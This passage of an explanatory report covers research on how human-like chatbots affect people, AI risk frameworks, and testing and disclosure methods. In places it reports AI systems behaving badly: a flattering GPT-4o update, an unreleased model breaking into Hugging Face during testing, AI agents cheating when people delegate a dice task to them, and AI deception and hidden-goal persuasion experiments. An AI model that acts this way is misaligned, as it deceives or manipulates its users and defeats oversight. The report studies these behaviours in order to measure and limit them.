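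The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it can't predict a person's answer from the faces, it scores higher by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it then labelled every face "sad".

New participants judged more faces, and after each answer they saw the program's answer and could change their own. They gradually learned its bias. By the last block of trials, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the program's were "sad". People who saw other humans' answers developed no significant bias.

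The researchers also misled some participants about where the answers came from:

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Average rise in "sad" answers | Changed their answer after disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 6.4 pp | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 pp | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 pp | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 pp (not significant) | 11.3% |

People changed their answer about half as often when they thought the program was a person. The human label therefore made the program less influential, whereas Ballot and colleagues found that a human label increased persuasion when the subject was a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. People may expect a machine to be better than a person at averaging 12 faces and worse at discussing politics and health. Because the program didn't converse, the experiment tested only the effect of the label, not of a human-like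 manner.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar pattern with a social stereotype, which matters more than sad faces in a laboratory. They asked Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw these images became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Those who saw abstract patterns did not. If employers learned this association, it could harm applicants who had never seen the images, although the experiment tested guesses about people's jobs, not hiring decisions.

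The same process can improve people's judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After practice with an accurate program, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. A biased program influenced participants as much as the accurate one did, but they thought it had influenced them less.

### Whether human-like machines make people seem less human

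Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill studied human-likeness more directly. Their experiments, discussed in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, suggest that when people see AI agents as more human-like, they may see actual humans as less human-like. The review adds that this could affect how managers treat workers. One possible reason for the change in perception is that people value one another partly for abilities that machines seemed to lack. If a machine can joke and sympathise, those abilities no longer set people apart.

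The comparison could also work the other way, because a chatbot's readiness to sympathise with anyone might make a friend's sympathy seem more valuable. People who see others as less human may not treat them worse, and a short experiment can't show whether the perception lasts. At work, AI may dehumanise people for reasons unrelated to how human it seems. According to the same review, employers who use AI to monitor workers may prioritise data and ignore human needs. A system with no name or voice could have this effect just as easily.

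### Letting a machine cheat

Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied how delegating a task to a machine affects people's honesty. Participants rolled dice and reported the result, which they could lie about. Christakis reported in 2023 that about 5% were dishonest when they did the task themselves, 40% when they could delegate the dishonesty to another person and 50% when they could delegate it to a machine. When they could delegate the task to an AI agent that could decide to cheat, the figure was 88%.

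Delegation itself accounts for much of the rise, since the share was already 40% when people delegated to a human. Replacing the human with a machine added 10 percentage points, and letting the AI make the decision added another 38. People who leave the decision to an agent don't have to tell the lie or even ask for it, so they may find it easier to feel honest. These comparisons varied who did the task and how much discretion they had, but did not test whether a more human-like machine would encourage more cheating. The lower figure for human helpers gives little reason to expect that it would.

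Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which group members had to contribute to a common good or risk a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their moves to an artificial agent, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. An agent with a fixed plan may help because it keeps contributing when a person might stop out of irritation at someone else's last move. In the dice task, by contrast, people could most easily use the agent to profit from a lie.

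### The theory of "robotoid humanness"

In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and Jean-Paul Peronard propose that people who deal repeatedly with human-like machines become more like machines themselves, a change they call "robotoid humanness". Customer-service robots copy human gestures, speech and emotional cues, and people instinctively mirror whoever they are talking to. The researchers predict that over many exchanges people will adopt the robot's way of communicating, and the robot will adapt to them in turn.

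The theory also concerns how people form their sense of self. According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), it draws on predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts the world and itself and revises those predictions when they fail. Other people prompt these revisions by disagreeing and behaving unexpectedly. A chatbot that mostly affirms its users surprises them less, so their self-image and behaviour might become more fixed and predictable. The researchers expect this to happen faster when people let AI write their messages and dating profiles, or mistake its affirmation for a relationship.

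The University of Birmingham announced in *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* that the research "has found" such effects. But Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* that the paper is entirely theoretical and had no participants.

Toral-Manson's everyday examples don't fit the theory very well either. She told Nautilus that people change how they speak to voice assistants and tailor job applications to the software that screens them. But people probably do this because these systems interpret their words poorly, and a better conversational agent would remove the need. She also mentions writers who avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes them for a chatbot. They are adapting to AI by trying to sound less like it, much as podcasters seem to have dropped "delve".

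The researchers propose an experiment to measure whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably over repeated conversations with AI. The theory predicts the largest change with the most human-like agents. A good version would randomly assign people to spend several months with a human-like agent, a plain agent that gave the same information, or no agent. Before and after, researchers would record the participants talking with other people, because those who became more predictable only with the AI would just be adjusting to their listener, as people do with a small child. The researchers would then calculate how easily a language model could predict the participants' next words and check whether participants had become more similar to one another.

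### Practice with a patient partner

Conversation with AI might instead help people get along better with one another. A shy person can use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk with a boss as many times as necessary, and it won't laugh or lose patience. Human-like robots have helped some autistic children improve their social skills. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior* links employees' perception of empathy in AI to helping others more, but kind people may simply be quicker to see empathy in a machine.

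The trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Fang and colleagues gave no sign that weeks of chatting with an AI improve people's social lives. But neither trial was designed to teach social skills. A program that coaches people and then sends them to talk to another person might do better than a companion that keeps them talking to it.

The kind of social practice people get from an agent probably matters more than the amount. Someone can learn to put a feeling into words by talking to an endlessly patient agent, but they get no practice in waiting for a turn, noticing that a friend is bored or making peace after an argument. People who get used to an agent without needs of its own may find those tasks more tiresome.

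A driving experiment shows how people can lose a social habit when a machine makes it unnecessary. Christakis describes research led by Shirado in which people repeatedly played "chicken", a game in which two cars head toward each other and someone has to swerve. Some players had automatic steering or braking, so they didn't need to work out who should give way. When they later drove without it, they were less likely to take turns giving way and crashed more often. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one measured how people treated each other after the machine was gone. The assistance had no human-like features, so the experiment supports the general idea of spillover but not a special role for human-likeness.

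### The missing unexposed group

If AI is changing manners across a whole society, comparing people who use it with people who don't could miss most of the change. Suppose that chatbots make each user 2 points ruder on some scale. Suppose also that ruder users change what everyone considers normal, which makes users and non-users alike another 5 points ruder. A survey would then find:

difference between users and non-users = (2 + 5) − 5 = 2

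The true effect is 7 points for users and 5 for non-users, but the survey shows only the 2-point difference between them. An ordinary randomised trial that assigns some people to use a chatbot and others to avoid it can also measure only this difference, because both groups live in the same society and hear the same changed speech. Spillovers by definition violate the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which statisticians call "no interference".

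Comparing society before and after chatbots appeared would capture the full 7 points, but it would also include the effects of everything else that changed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when many people were still readjusting to social life after the pandemic, so a change in loneliness or courtesy since then could have several causes.

Yakura and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing words instead of people. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT may have shifted the whole language, including the words in their synthetic controls, in which case their method would show only how much more ChatGPT's favoured words had shifted than the rest. They also had the advantage that, for about 18 months, one model with an unusual vocabulary dominated the market, so researchers could trace the spread of "delve" through the population. Researchers have no comparable way to tell whether an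 impatient remark results from talking with a chatbot, and even vocabulary is harder to trace now that people use a variety of models.

Christakis and Shirado could measure effects on whole groups because their groups had no contact with one another, and some had no bots. Outside the laboratory, researchers could come closest to this by randomly choosing entire schools or workplaces to receive a chatbot, then studying everyone in them, including those who never used it. They would need many schools or workplaces, because each would count as a single case. Some people in those without the chatbot would still use AI at home or meet others who did, so the trial would probably underestimate the total effect.

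## Whether AI risk discussion has neglected these effects, and why

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can't reveal all of an effect that spreads to people who never used a chatbot, so somebody has to suspect the effect and look for it. Several researchers think people who assess AI risks haven't looked hard enough. Their argument has four premises: talking with human-like AI changes people, very many people do so, the changes may be hard to reverse, and risk assessors give these changes less attention than they warrant.

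The last premise is partly a judgement about priorities. Chatbots' effects on their users could get far less attention than cyberattacks and still get enough. What matters is how much good further work would do:

value of more attention = expected harm × share of that harm that further work would prevent

People who agree on what every experiment shows can still disagree about whether AI risk discussion has neglected these effects, because they expect different amounts of harm or differ on how preventable they think it is.

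### Complaints of neglect

In December 2023, Christakis wrote that most people thinking about AI and social life were focusing on how humans relate to AI, and that too few were asking how humans would treat each other in its presence. He called on governments to check more closely whether AI systems serve human social interests, and to provide for more safety testing.

Myra Cheng, who also led the experiments on advice about quarrels, wrote *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (2024) with DeVrio and other colleagues. It describes anthropomorphism in AI as "vastly overlooked, understudied, and underspecified". Their examples include chatbots that claim to have eaten pizza or to have a child. They worried that better-known problems, such as unfair treatment of some groups, were drawing attention away from emotional dependence and from AI that imitates real people without their consent. But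 they also took fairness research as a model, because making fairness a central concern had led researchers to develop clearer concepts of unfairness and better tools for measuring and reducing it.

In May 2025, Peter, Riemer and West complained in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* that the AI industry was putting much of its effort into reasoning while progress in communication "remains underappreciated". They expect warnings against anthropomorphism to become less effective because conversational agents now really do communicate like humans.

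Some people who worry about AI's largest risks complain that politicians and journalists list bias, misinformation and election manipulation as AI's immediate harms but rarely mention AI romantic partners. They fear a repeat of social media, whose effects on young people became apparent only after about a decade of wide use.

These complaints partly conflict. Christakis thought relations between humans and AI already had most people's attention, while Cheng and colleagues thought a central part of those relations was being overlooked. Each complaint is also about a different topic getting the attention instead, and none includes a count of how much attention any topic gets. Researchers who call for more work on their own subject have an interest in finding it neglected, though they may still be right.

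### Whether the effects are real, widespread and lasting

The evidence supports the first premise better for some effects than for others. Conversations with AI clearly change opinions and choices, at least for a while, but the evidence that human-likeness is responsible is much weaker. Human-like cues did not raise trust in the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, and Boissin and colleagues found that an AI corrected false beliefs equally well whether or not it seemed human. Attachment is the clearest exception, because people became more attached to a warm AI than to a cold one. The argument that AI risk discussion has neglected these effects is therefore stronger for conversational AI in general than for human-likeness in particular.

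The premise about reach is the easiest to defend, since ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. Companion chatbots were widely used even before ChatGPT. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that Xiaoice, which Microsoft created in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its developers explicitly optimised it for long conversations. In their own study, sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

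With so many users, even very rare harms would affect large numbers of people, and no ordinary trial could detect them. Suppose that researchers follow 2,000 people, about as many as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, and none of them comes to serious harm. By a standard approximation, the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

3 / number of people = 3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

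Among a billion users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people, though the true number could be zero. A reassuring result from a trial of this size therefore can't rule out harm on that scale, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that the harm exists.

Irreversibility has the weakest support of the three. In the experiments that followed people up, most of the shift in political opinion faded within about a month. Podcasters dropped "delve" after a couple of years, and OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. But restoring an old model is easier than reversing a change in people's habits, and nobody has followed children who grew up with chatbots into adulthood. In May 2025, Peter and colleagues thought the next two years would be crucial for regulation because companies were under growing commercial pressure to make their models more engaging, according to the University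 of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025). That pressure is a reason to expect regulation to become harder, but it isn't evidence that the effects on users are permanent.

### Counting mentions

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published frameworks, gives a rough measure of how much attention different risks receive. When it launched in 2024, 41% of the frameworks covered human-computer interaction and 44% covered misinformation, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that 76% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems and more than 70% mentioned privacy and security.

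A subject that appears in 41% of frameworks is hardly "vastly overlooked", but that figure could overstate the attention that human-like AI gets. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts anthropomorphism in a broad subcategory called "Overreliance and unsafe use", which also includes trusting and relying on AI. People can do both without finding AI human. A framework also counts the same whether it devotes a sentence or a chapter to the subject.

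On the other hand, the 41% misses some frameworks that discuss persuasion, because the database's editors put targeted manipulation of beliefs under malicious actors and false information under misinformation. The launch figures also predate the GPT-4o update and most of the reports of chatbot-related delusions. They show that attention was uneven in 2024, but not whether that was unreasonable.

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced for governments, is a better guide to official thinking. Its second edition, published in February 2026, covers AI's impact on human autonomy, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The edition also warns about people's emotional bonds with chatbots. The field's main survey therefore does cover these effects.

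According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses influence and manipulation under malicious use, which covers cases where somebody intends harm. But a chatbot can learn to flatter because its users reward flattery, without anyone intending harm. A reader who looks for manipulation only under malicious use could miss this unplanned kind.

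### What AI companies track

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked in its original framework of December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025.

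Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Testers can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
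- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. Persuasion could meet the severity criterion, since grave injury to three in every million users of a service with a billion users would mean 3,000 people. Its novelty is arguable, because propaganda is old but the ability to hold cheap private conversations with millions of people is new. The last criterion is much harder to meet because it excludes any harm that builds up over years and that society could in principle repair, even if nobody ever does.

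OpenAI did not drop the subject entirely. It continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations, and study what it calls the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models. It also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

Reactions to OpenAI leaving persuasion out of its updated safety framework were mixed. In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objects that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, even if it doesn't threaten humanity. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI finds the change reasonable, saying that persuasion is difficult to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical weapon. Experiments support his second point, since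 largely the same ability is used to argue people into false beliefs and out of them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* suggests that OpenAI left persuasion out because it regards the risk as mundane and reversible, and doubts that the risk will stay that way.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months later, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. In April 2026 the company also added lower thresholds in certain domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

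Two leading companies drew opposite conclusions within half a year, which suggests that the evidence did not settle the question. Even DeepMind's threshold covers only some of the critics' concerns. Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie would not have reached it, because nobody was misusing the chatbot and one man's death would not count as harm on a severe scale.

European regulators also wavered. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament were concerned that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, from July 2025, does name harmful manipulation among the main risks that signatories must assess.

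OpenAI is now revising its framework again, but for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

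In the Astra case, tracking a risk led OpenAI to pause training for about two weeks and make monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power. The same framework would not have required anything comparable if OpenAI had found that Astra was unusually good at manipulating its users.

Mental health has meanwhile become a routine part of testing outside the framework. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and described work with more than 170 mental health experts that had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 versions of leading models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes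 responded poorly when users asked for stories or role-play about suicide.

Most of this attention goes to people in acute danger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most tests in the area had concentrated on emergencies, and presented one that also covers everyday conversations. It is much harder to find a company test of whether ordinary users become less willing to apologise to their friends.

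### Sudden catastrophe and gradual disempowerment

One proposed reason for the neglect is that people who study catastrophic risk expect catastrophe to be sudden. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that discussion largely focuses on two scenarios. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for example to create a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system with the wrong goals abruptly turns on humans, perhaps after deceiving them. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" fits this expectation of sudden catastrophe.

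Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without either scenario occurring. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so they have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy and content.

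If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to represent its citizens. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose out to competitors that don't. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could eventually be unable to get even basic necessities, even if no AI ever seizes power.

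Human-like agents have only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention companionship as one of the roles in which machines could outcompete people, and seeming human is much of what the customer pays for there. In most of the other roles, it doesn't matter whether the machine seems human. A company will replace its accountants with software that has no name or personality if the software is good enough.

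The argument is theoretical and assumes that AI will become more competitive than people at almost everything. Trials of AI companions provide no evidence that the companions weaken people's influence over the economy or the state. But if the argument is right, slow social changes could be part of a catastrophe, so studying them need not distract from work on catastrophic risk. The paper is also mixed evidence of neglect. It criticises researchers on existential risk for concentrating on abrupt events, but it was written by such researchers.

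### Tests without people, commercial pressure and divided disciplines

The pace of model releases is another plausible reason. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for one update, on 7 October 2026 and the one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 41 days later. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues would have taken 28 of those days, not counting the time needed to recruit 2,000 people and analyse the results.

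Companies and outside testers therefore often use a second AI to play the user, as Transluce did and as OpenAI does in some of its mental health tests. This is quick, and it can reveal that a model encourages a delusion. But it can't measure attachment or spillover, because a simulated user has no life outside the test. Fast automated testing is much better suited to risks that depend only on what a model can do, such as writing a working cyberattack, so companies may end up knowing most about the risks that are easiest to test.

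Slow, scattered harm also attracts less notice than an accident. The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a specific event to investigate. If people gradually become less patient with one another, there is no single event to investigate, and each person's impatience could have other causes.

Commercial incentives are the most obvious possible reason for any neglect of these effects. The researchers at the Universities of Sydney and Washington warn that giving chatbots engaging personalities could make them "sticky", so that people use them for longer and reveal more about themselves. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in comments to Fortune whether OpenAI had dropped persuasion to chase revenue. He offered no evidence of that motive, and OpenAI gave a different explanation. Companies have also taken part in research that could embarrass them, including OpenAI's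 trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Commercial pressure is a better explanation for companies making chatbots warm than for any neglect of the consequences by independent researchers.

Academic divisions may explain more of the neglect. A later version of *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, addressed to machine-learning researchers, acknowledges that psychologists and specialists in human-computer and human-robot interaction have long studied anthropomorphism. Nass and Reeves, for example, ran experiments on social responses to computers in the 1990s. On this account, mainly the people who build language models neglected the subject. They could partly correct that by reading and hiring from other fields, without waiting decades for new research.

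The best-supported of these explanations are the focus on abrupt harm and the reliance on simulated users, because both are visible in published documents. The others are reasonable guesses about motives and habits. None of these explanations shows that the resulting priorities are wrong.

### Early warnings and their priority

Some safety researchers took persuasion by AI seriously before ChatGPT existed. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, imagines an AI companion that forms an emotional bond with its user over several months and then affects the user's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. It also imagines an assistant so reliable on everyday questions that people let it choose their news. The essay gives each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, but calls these numbers "very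 made-up".

One prediction in the essay was that companies would train models on naive feedback from customers, and that the resulting systems would tell people what they wanted to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, fits that description closely.

In March 2023, Burtell and Woodside were already concerned about persuasion that nobody intends. They describe Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check whether the company's LaMDA model used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, though Google had never wanted it to convince him of that. They also predicted that companies would advertise through virtual romantic partners, for instance by having one suggest a restaurant that had paid for the mention.

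Google DeepMind's *All Too Human?* followed in 2024 and examined the risks of human-like AI. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute also helped run the largest persuasion experiments so far. At least some people in AI safety therefore seem to have been paying attention, though their work can fairly be criticised for focusing heavily on persuasion and individual users, with much less on spillover to people who never used the AI.

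Many of those who did pay attention also decided that other problems were worse. The persuasion essay describes persuasion as a significantly smaller threat than the usual scenarios in which AI pursues the wrong goals, perhaps ten times smaller, though still worth working on. If attention should match the size of each risk, that estimate implies that persuasion should get about a tenth as much. In the MIT database, human-computer interaction appears in more than half as many frameworks as AI system safety does. Mentions are a poor measure of effort, and the categories don't match exactly, but the same figures could easily be used to argue that these effects get too much attention.

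OpenAI's experience in August 2026 strengthens the case for putting graver risks first. The company was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A safety team that has just missed a break-in has good reason to deal with that before it studies how AI agents change human behaviour. But the two jobs mostly need different people. A psychologist who can run a month-long trial would not be much help in securing a server, so a well-funded company can do both.

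The essay's author also warned that fears about technology and public reasoning tend to be overblown, arguing that social media, for example, probably doesn't increase polarisation. Some claims about human-like AI are open to the same criticism. The University of Sydney announced that chatbots "are becoming irresistible", but the warm AI lost most of its advantage in appeal during the month-long trial. The announcement also repeats a claim from a controversial Reddit study that AI bots were up to six times more persuasive than people. In the controlled debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than ordinary people unless it had personal details about its opponent.

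### Whether seeming human could make people more careful

Some people who fear powerful AI see an advantage in human-like agents. Most people find it hard to worry about a computer program, but they know from experience that capable humans with goals of their own can be dangerous. If assistants seemed more like people, with memories, plans and occasional alarming behaviour, the public might grasp the danger while AI was still too weak to take over. On this view, making chatbots seem less human could remove a useful warning.

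The argument depends on what kind of human people compare an AI to. Someone who thinks of an AI as a talented stranger may be wary of it, while someone who thinks of it as a friend may defend it against criticism. People may also assume that a human-like AI has a conscience, as most humans do, although a pleasant manner isn't evidence of one.

The limited evidence suggests that people respond to human-like agents with affection more than caution. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner made people more inclined to see the AI as a friend. Companies that want loyal customers will also try to make their agents likeable, so most people are unlikely to encounter an alarming agent first. An experiment could test this by showing people the same dangerous behaviour from a human-like and a machine-like agent and asking how much they would restrict each.

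### Effects that Weizenbaum described

Many of these effects were foreseen. In the 1960s, Weizenbaum described people confiding in his chatbot, ELIZA, and feeling understood by it, and in 1976 he wrote of delusional thinking. His work was not forgotten, since the persuasion essay cites ELIZA as a reason to expect that people will easily form relationships with AI characters.

Weizenbaum could hardly have foreseen all of these effects from ELIZA, however. The program did not learn from its users' approval, so he could not have seen from it that approval can teach a machine to flatter. It had no facts to offer, so it couldn't have talked anyone out of a conspiracy theory. He was also unlikely to predict that a chatbot would change people's vocabulary, such as by getting podcasters to say "delve".

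A warning as general as his also leaves out much of what a company needs to know before it can act, such as how many people are affected, who they are, and after how much use. OpenAI, for example, knew about sycophancy in general but did not test for it before the GPT-4o update.

Unforeseen effects call for a different kind of preparation. OpenAI's original framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version no longer mentions them explicitly, and the company now revises the framework once such a risk becomes known. That works tolerably well if a new effect appears quickly and the company can undo it, as with the flattering update, but badly if the effect takes years to appear, because a billion people may already have been exposed by then.

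## Measuring and limiting the effects: tests, disclosure and law

Most tests of AI before release examine only the model. A tester can count how often a chatbot writes "I missed you" to a returning user, but can't tell from the count how users react. They might find the remark silly, or they might start coming back every evening to hear it. To study these effects, researchers need human participants, enough time for habits to form, and a comparison group that used a different chatbot or none. They also have to measure what participants do after closing the app. Gausen contrasts this with a coding test, which needs to examine only the model's answers. Influence also depends on who the user is, how long the conversations last and where the AI is deployed.

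### Scoring the model

The simplest tests check whether a model refuses to influence people in unacceptable ways, but refusals can depend on small differences in wording. While preparing an experiment on persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". The model refused in five of ten trial runs. When they changed the ending to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", it complied in all ten.

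*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which one language model plays a user and holds five-turn conversations with the model under test. The conversations cover eight scenarios in four areas of use. The test measures 13 human-like behaviours. Three more language models label the replies for behaviours such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history, and a program counts first-person pronouns. The researchers tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four behaved similarly, mainly using first-person pronouns and building a relationship through empathy and validation. Most of the behaviours first appeared after several turns, so a test of single replies would have missed them.

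The researchers also had 1,101 people talk with either a highly or a minimally human-like system, and the behaviours the test counts predicted how human-like people found it. But seeming human isn't a harm in itself. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like cues made a chatbot seem more human without raising trust. The test also can't reveal attachment, because it covers only five turns with a simulated user. It is more useful for tracking whether a company's models are becoming more human-like, because the company can cheaply repeat it for every release.

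### Trials with people

Gausen's team at Britain's AI Security Institute divides influence into three capabilities and has studied each in experiments, with nearly 100,000 participants in total.

| Capability | What the model does | Participants | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | Deliberately and strategically misinforms a user | 16,000 | AI extracted secret information better than humans did |
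| Persuasion | Directly convinces a user to believe or do something | 77,000 | Increases of 12 to 16 percentage points from leading models |
| Relationship-seeking | Encourages a user to treat it as a social partner | 3,500 | People sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less |

The persuasion and relationship-seeking results come from experiments by Hackenburg and Kirk and their colleagues. In the deception experiments, people played games in which they had an incentive to withhold information from an AI partner, so an AI could gain by passing as a person.

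The three capabilities often work together, as Gausen acknowledges. A model might lie to win someone over and then use the rapport to persuade them. But sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because a reply that endorses a user's grudge need not be a deliberate lie, an attempt to persuade or a bid for friendship. All three also concern the person in the conversation, so research organised around them could easily overlook effects on other people, such as the friend who never receives an apology.

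Gausen's team considers randomised trials the gold standard for measuring effects on people. But Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), drawing on a workshop with 13 specialists, argue in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* that these trials, like surveys and interviews, often fail to capture relationships in which the user and the AI keep adapting to each other. They want researchers to combine long-term studies with ethnography (observing people in their daily lives).

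The two positions are compatible. An observer might notice that people have begun consulting a chatbot before ringing a friend, and a trial could then test whether a warmer chatbot makes this more common. But neither method solves the problem of how to study the most vulnerable users. Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to a chatbot they expect to encourage delusions, so trials will probably reveal least about the people in greatest danger.

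### Monitoring after release

Risk assessments usually take place before release or at fixed intervals, and Pi and colleagues argue that this suits harms from isolated incidents better than harms that build up through use. Monitoring after release can also detect effects too rare for any ordinary trial. Suppose that 0.1% of users suffer some harm each month, and a new version of a chatbot raises this to 0.12%. Among a billion users, that is 200,000 more people a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need roughly:

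people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.001 and 0.0012, the answer is about 430,000 people per group. That is far beyond any trial of AI companions so far, but a company with a billion users could reach it by giving the new version to a random sample of them first.

The company would still have to measure more than whether users like the product. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI got favourable results from users who tried the new version because they liked it. Chat logs can show that someone is writing to a chatbot at four in the morning, but not that they have stopped seeing their friends, so the company would also need to survey people from both groups, including those who had stopped using the product. It would need their consent to study such private matters. Outsiders would also need access, or the company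 alone would decide which results to publish. Even then, comparing the two groups would miss part of any spillover.

### Labels and stated intentions

Governments have relied heavily on identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure also tells them what the AI's instructions are meant to achieve and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. The model was given the instruction that had worked best in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which told it to use facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. The researchers presented the conversation to all participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

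The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group saw no label. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout it. For the third group, the card and banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion. This group's card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the core of its instructions word for word and revealed that it was supposed to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which label, if any, a person had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments accordingly.

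On a 100-point scale, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. An equivalence test ruled out any effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Compared with the AI label alone, the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

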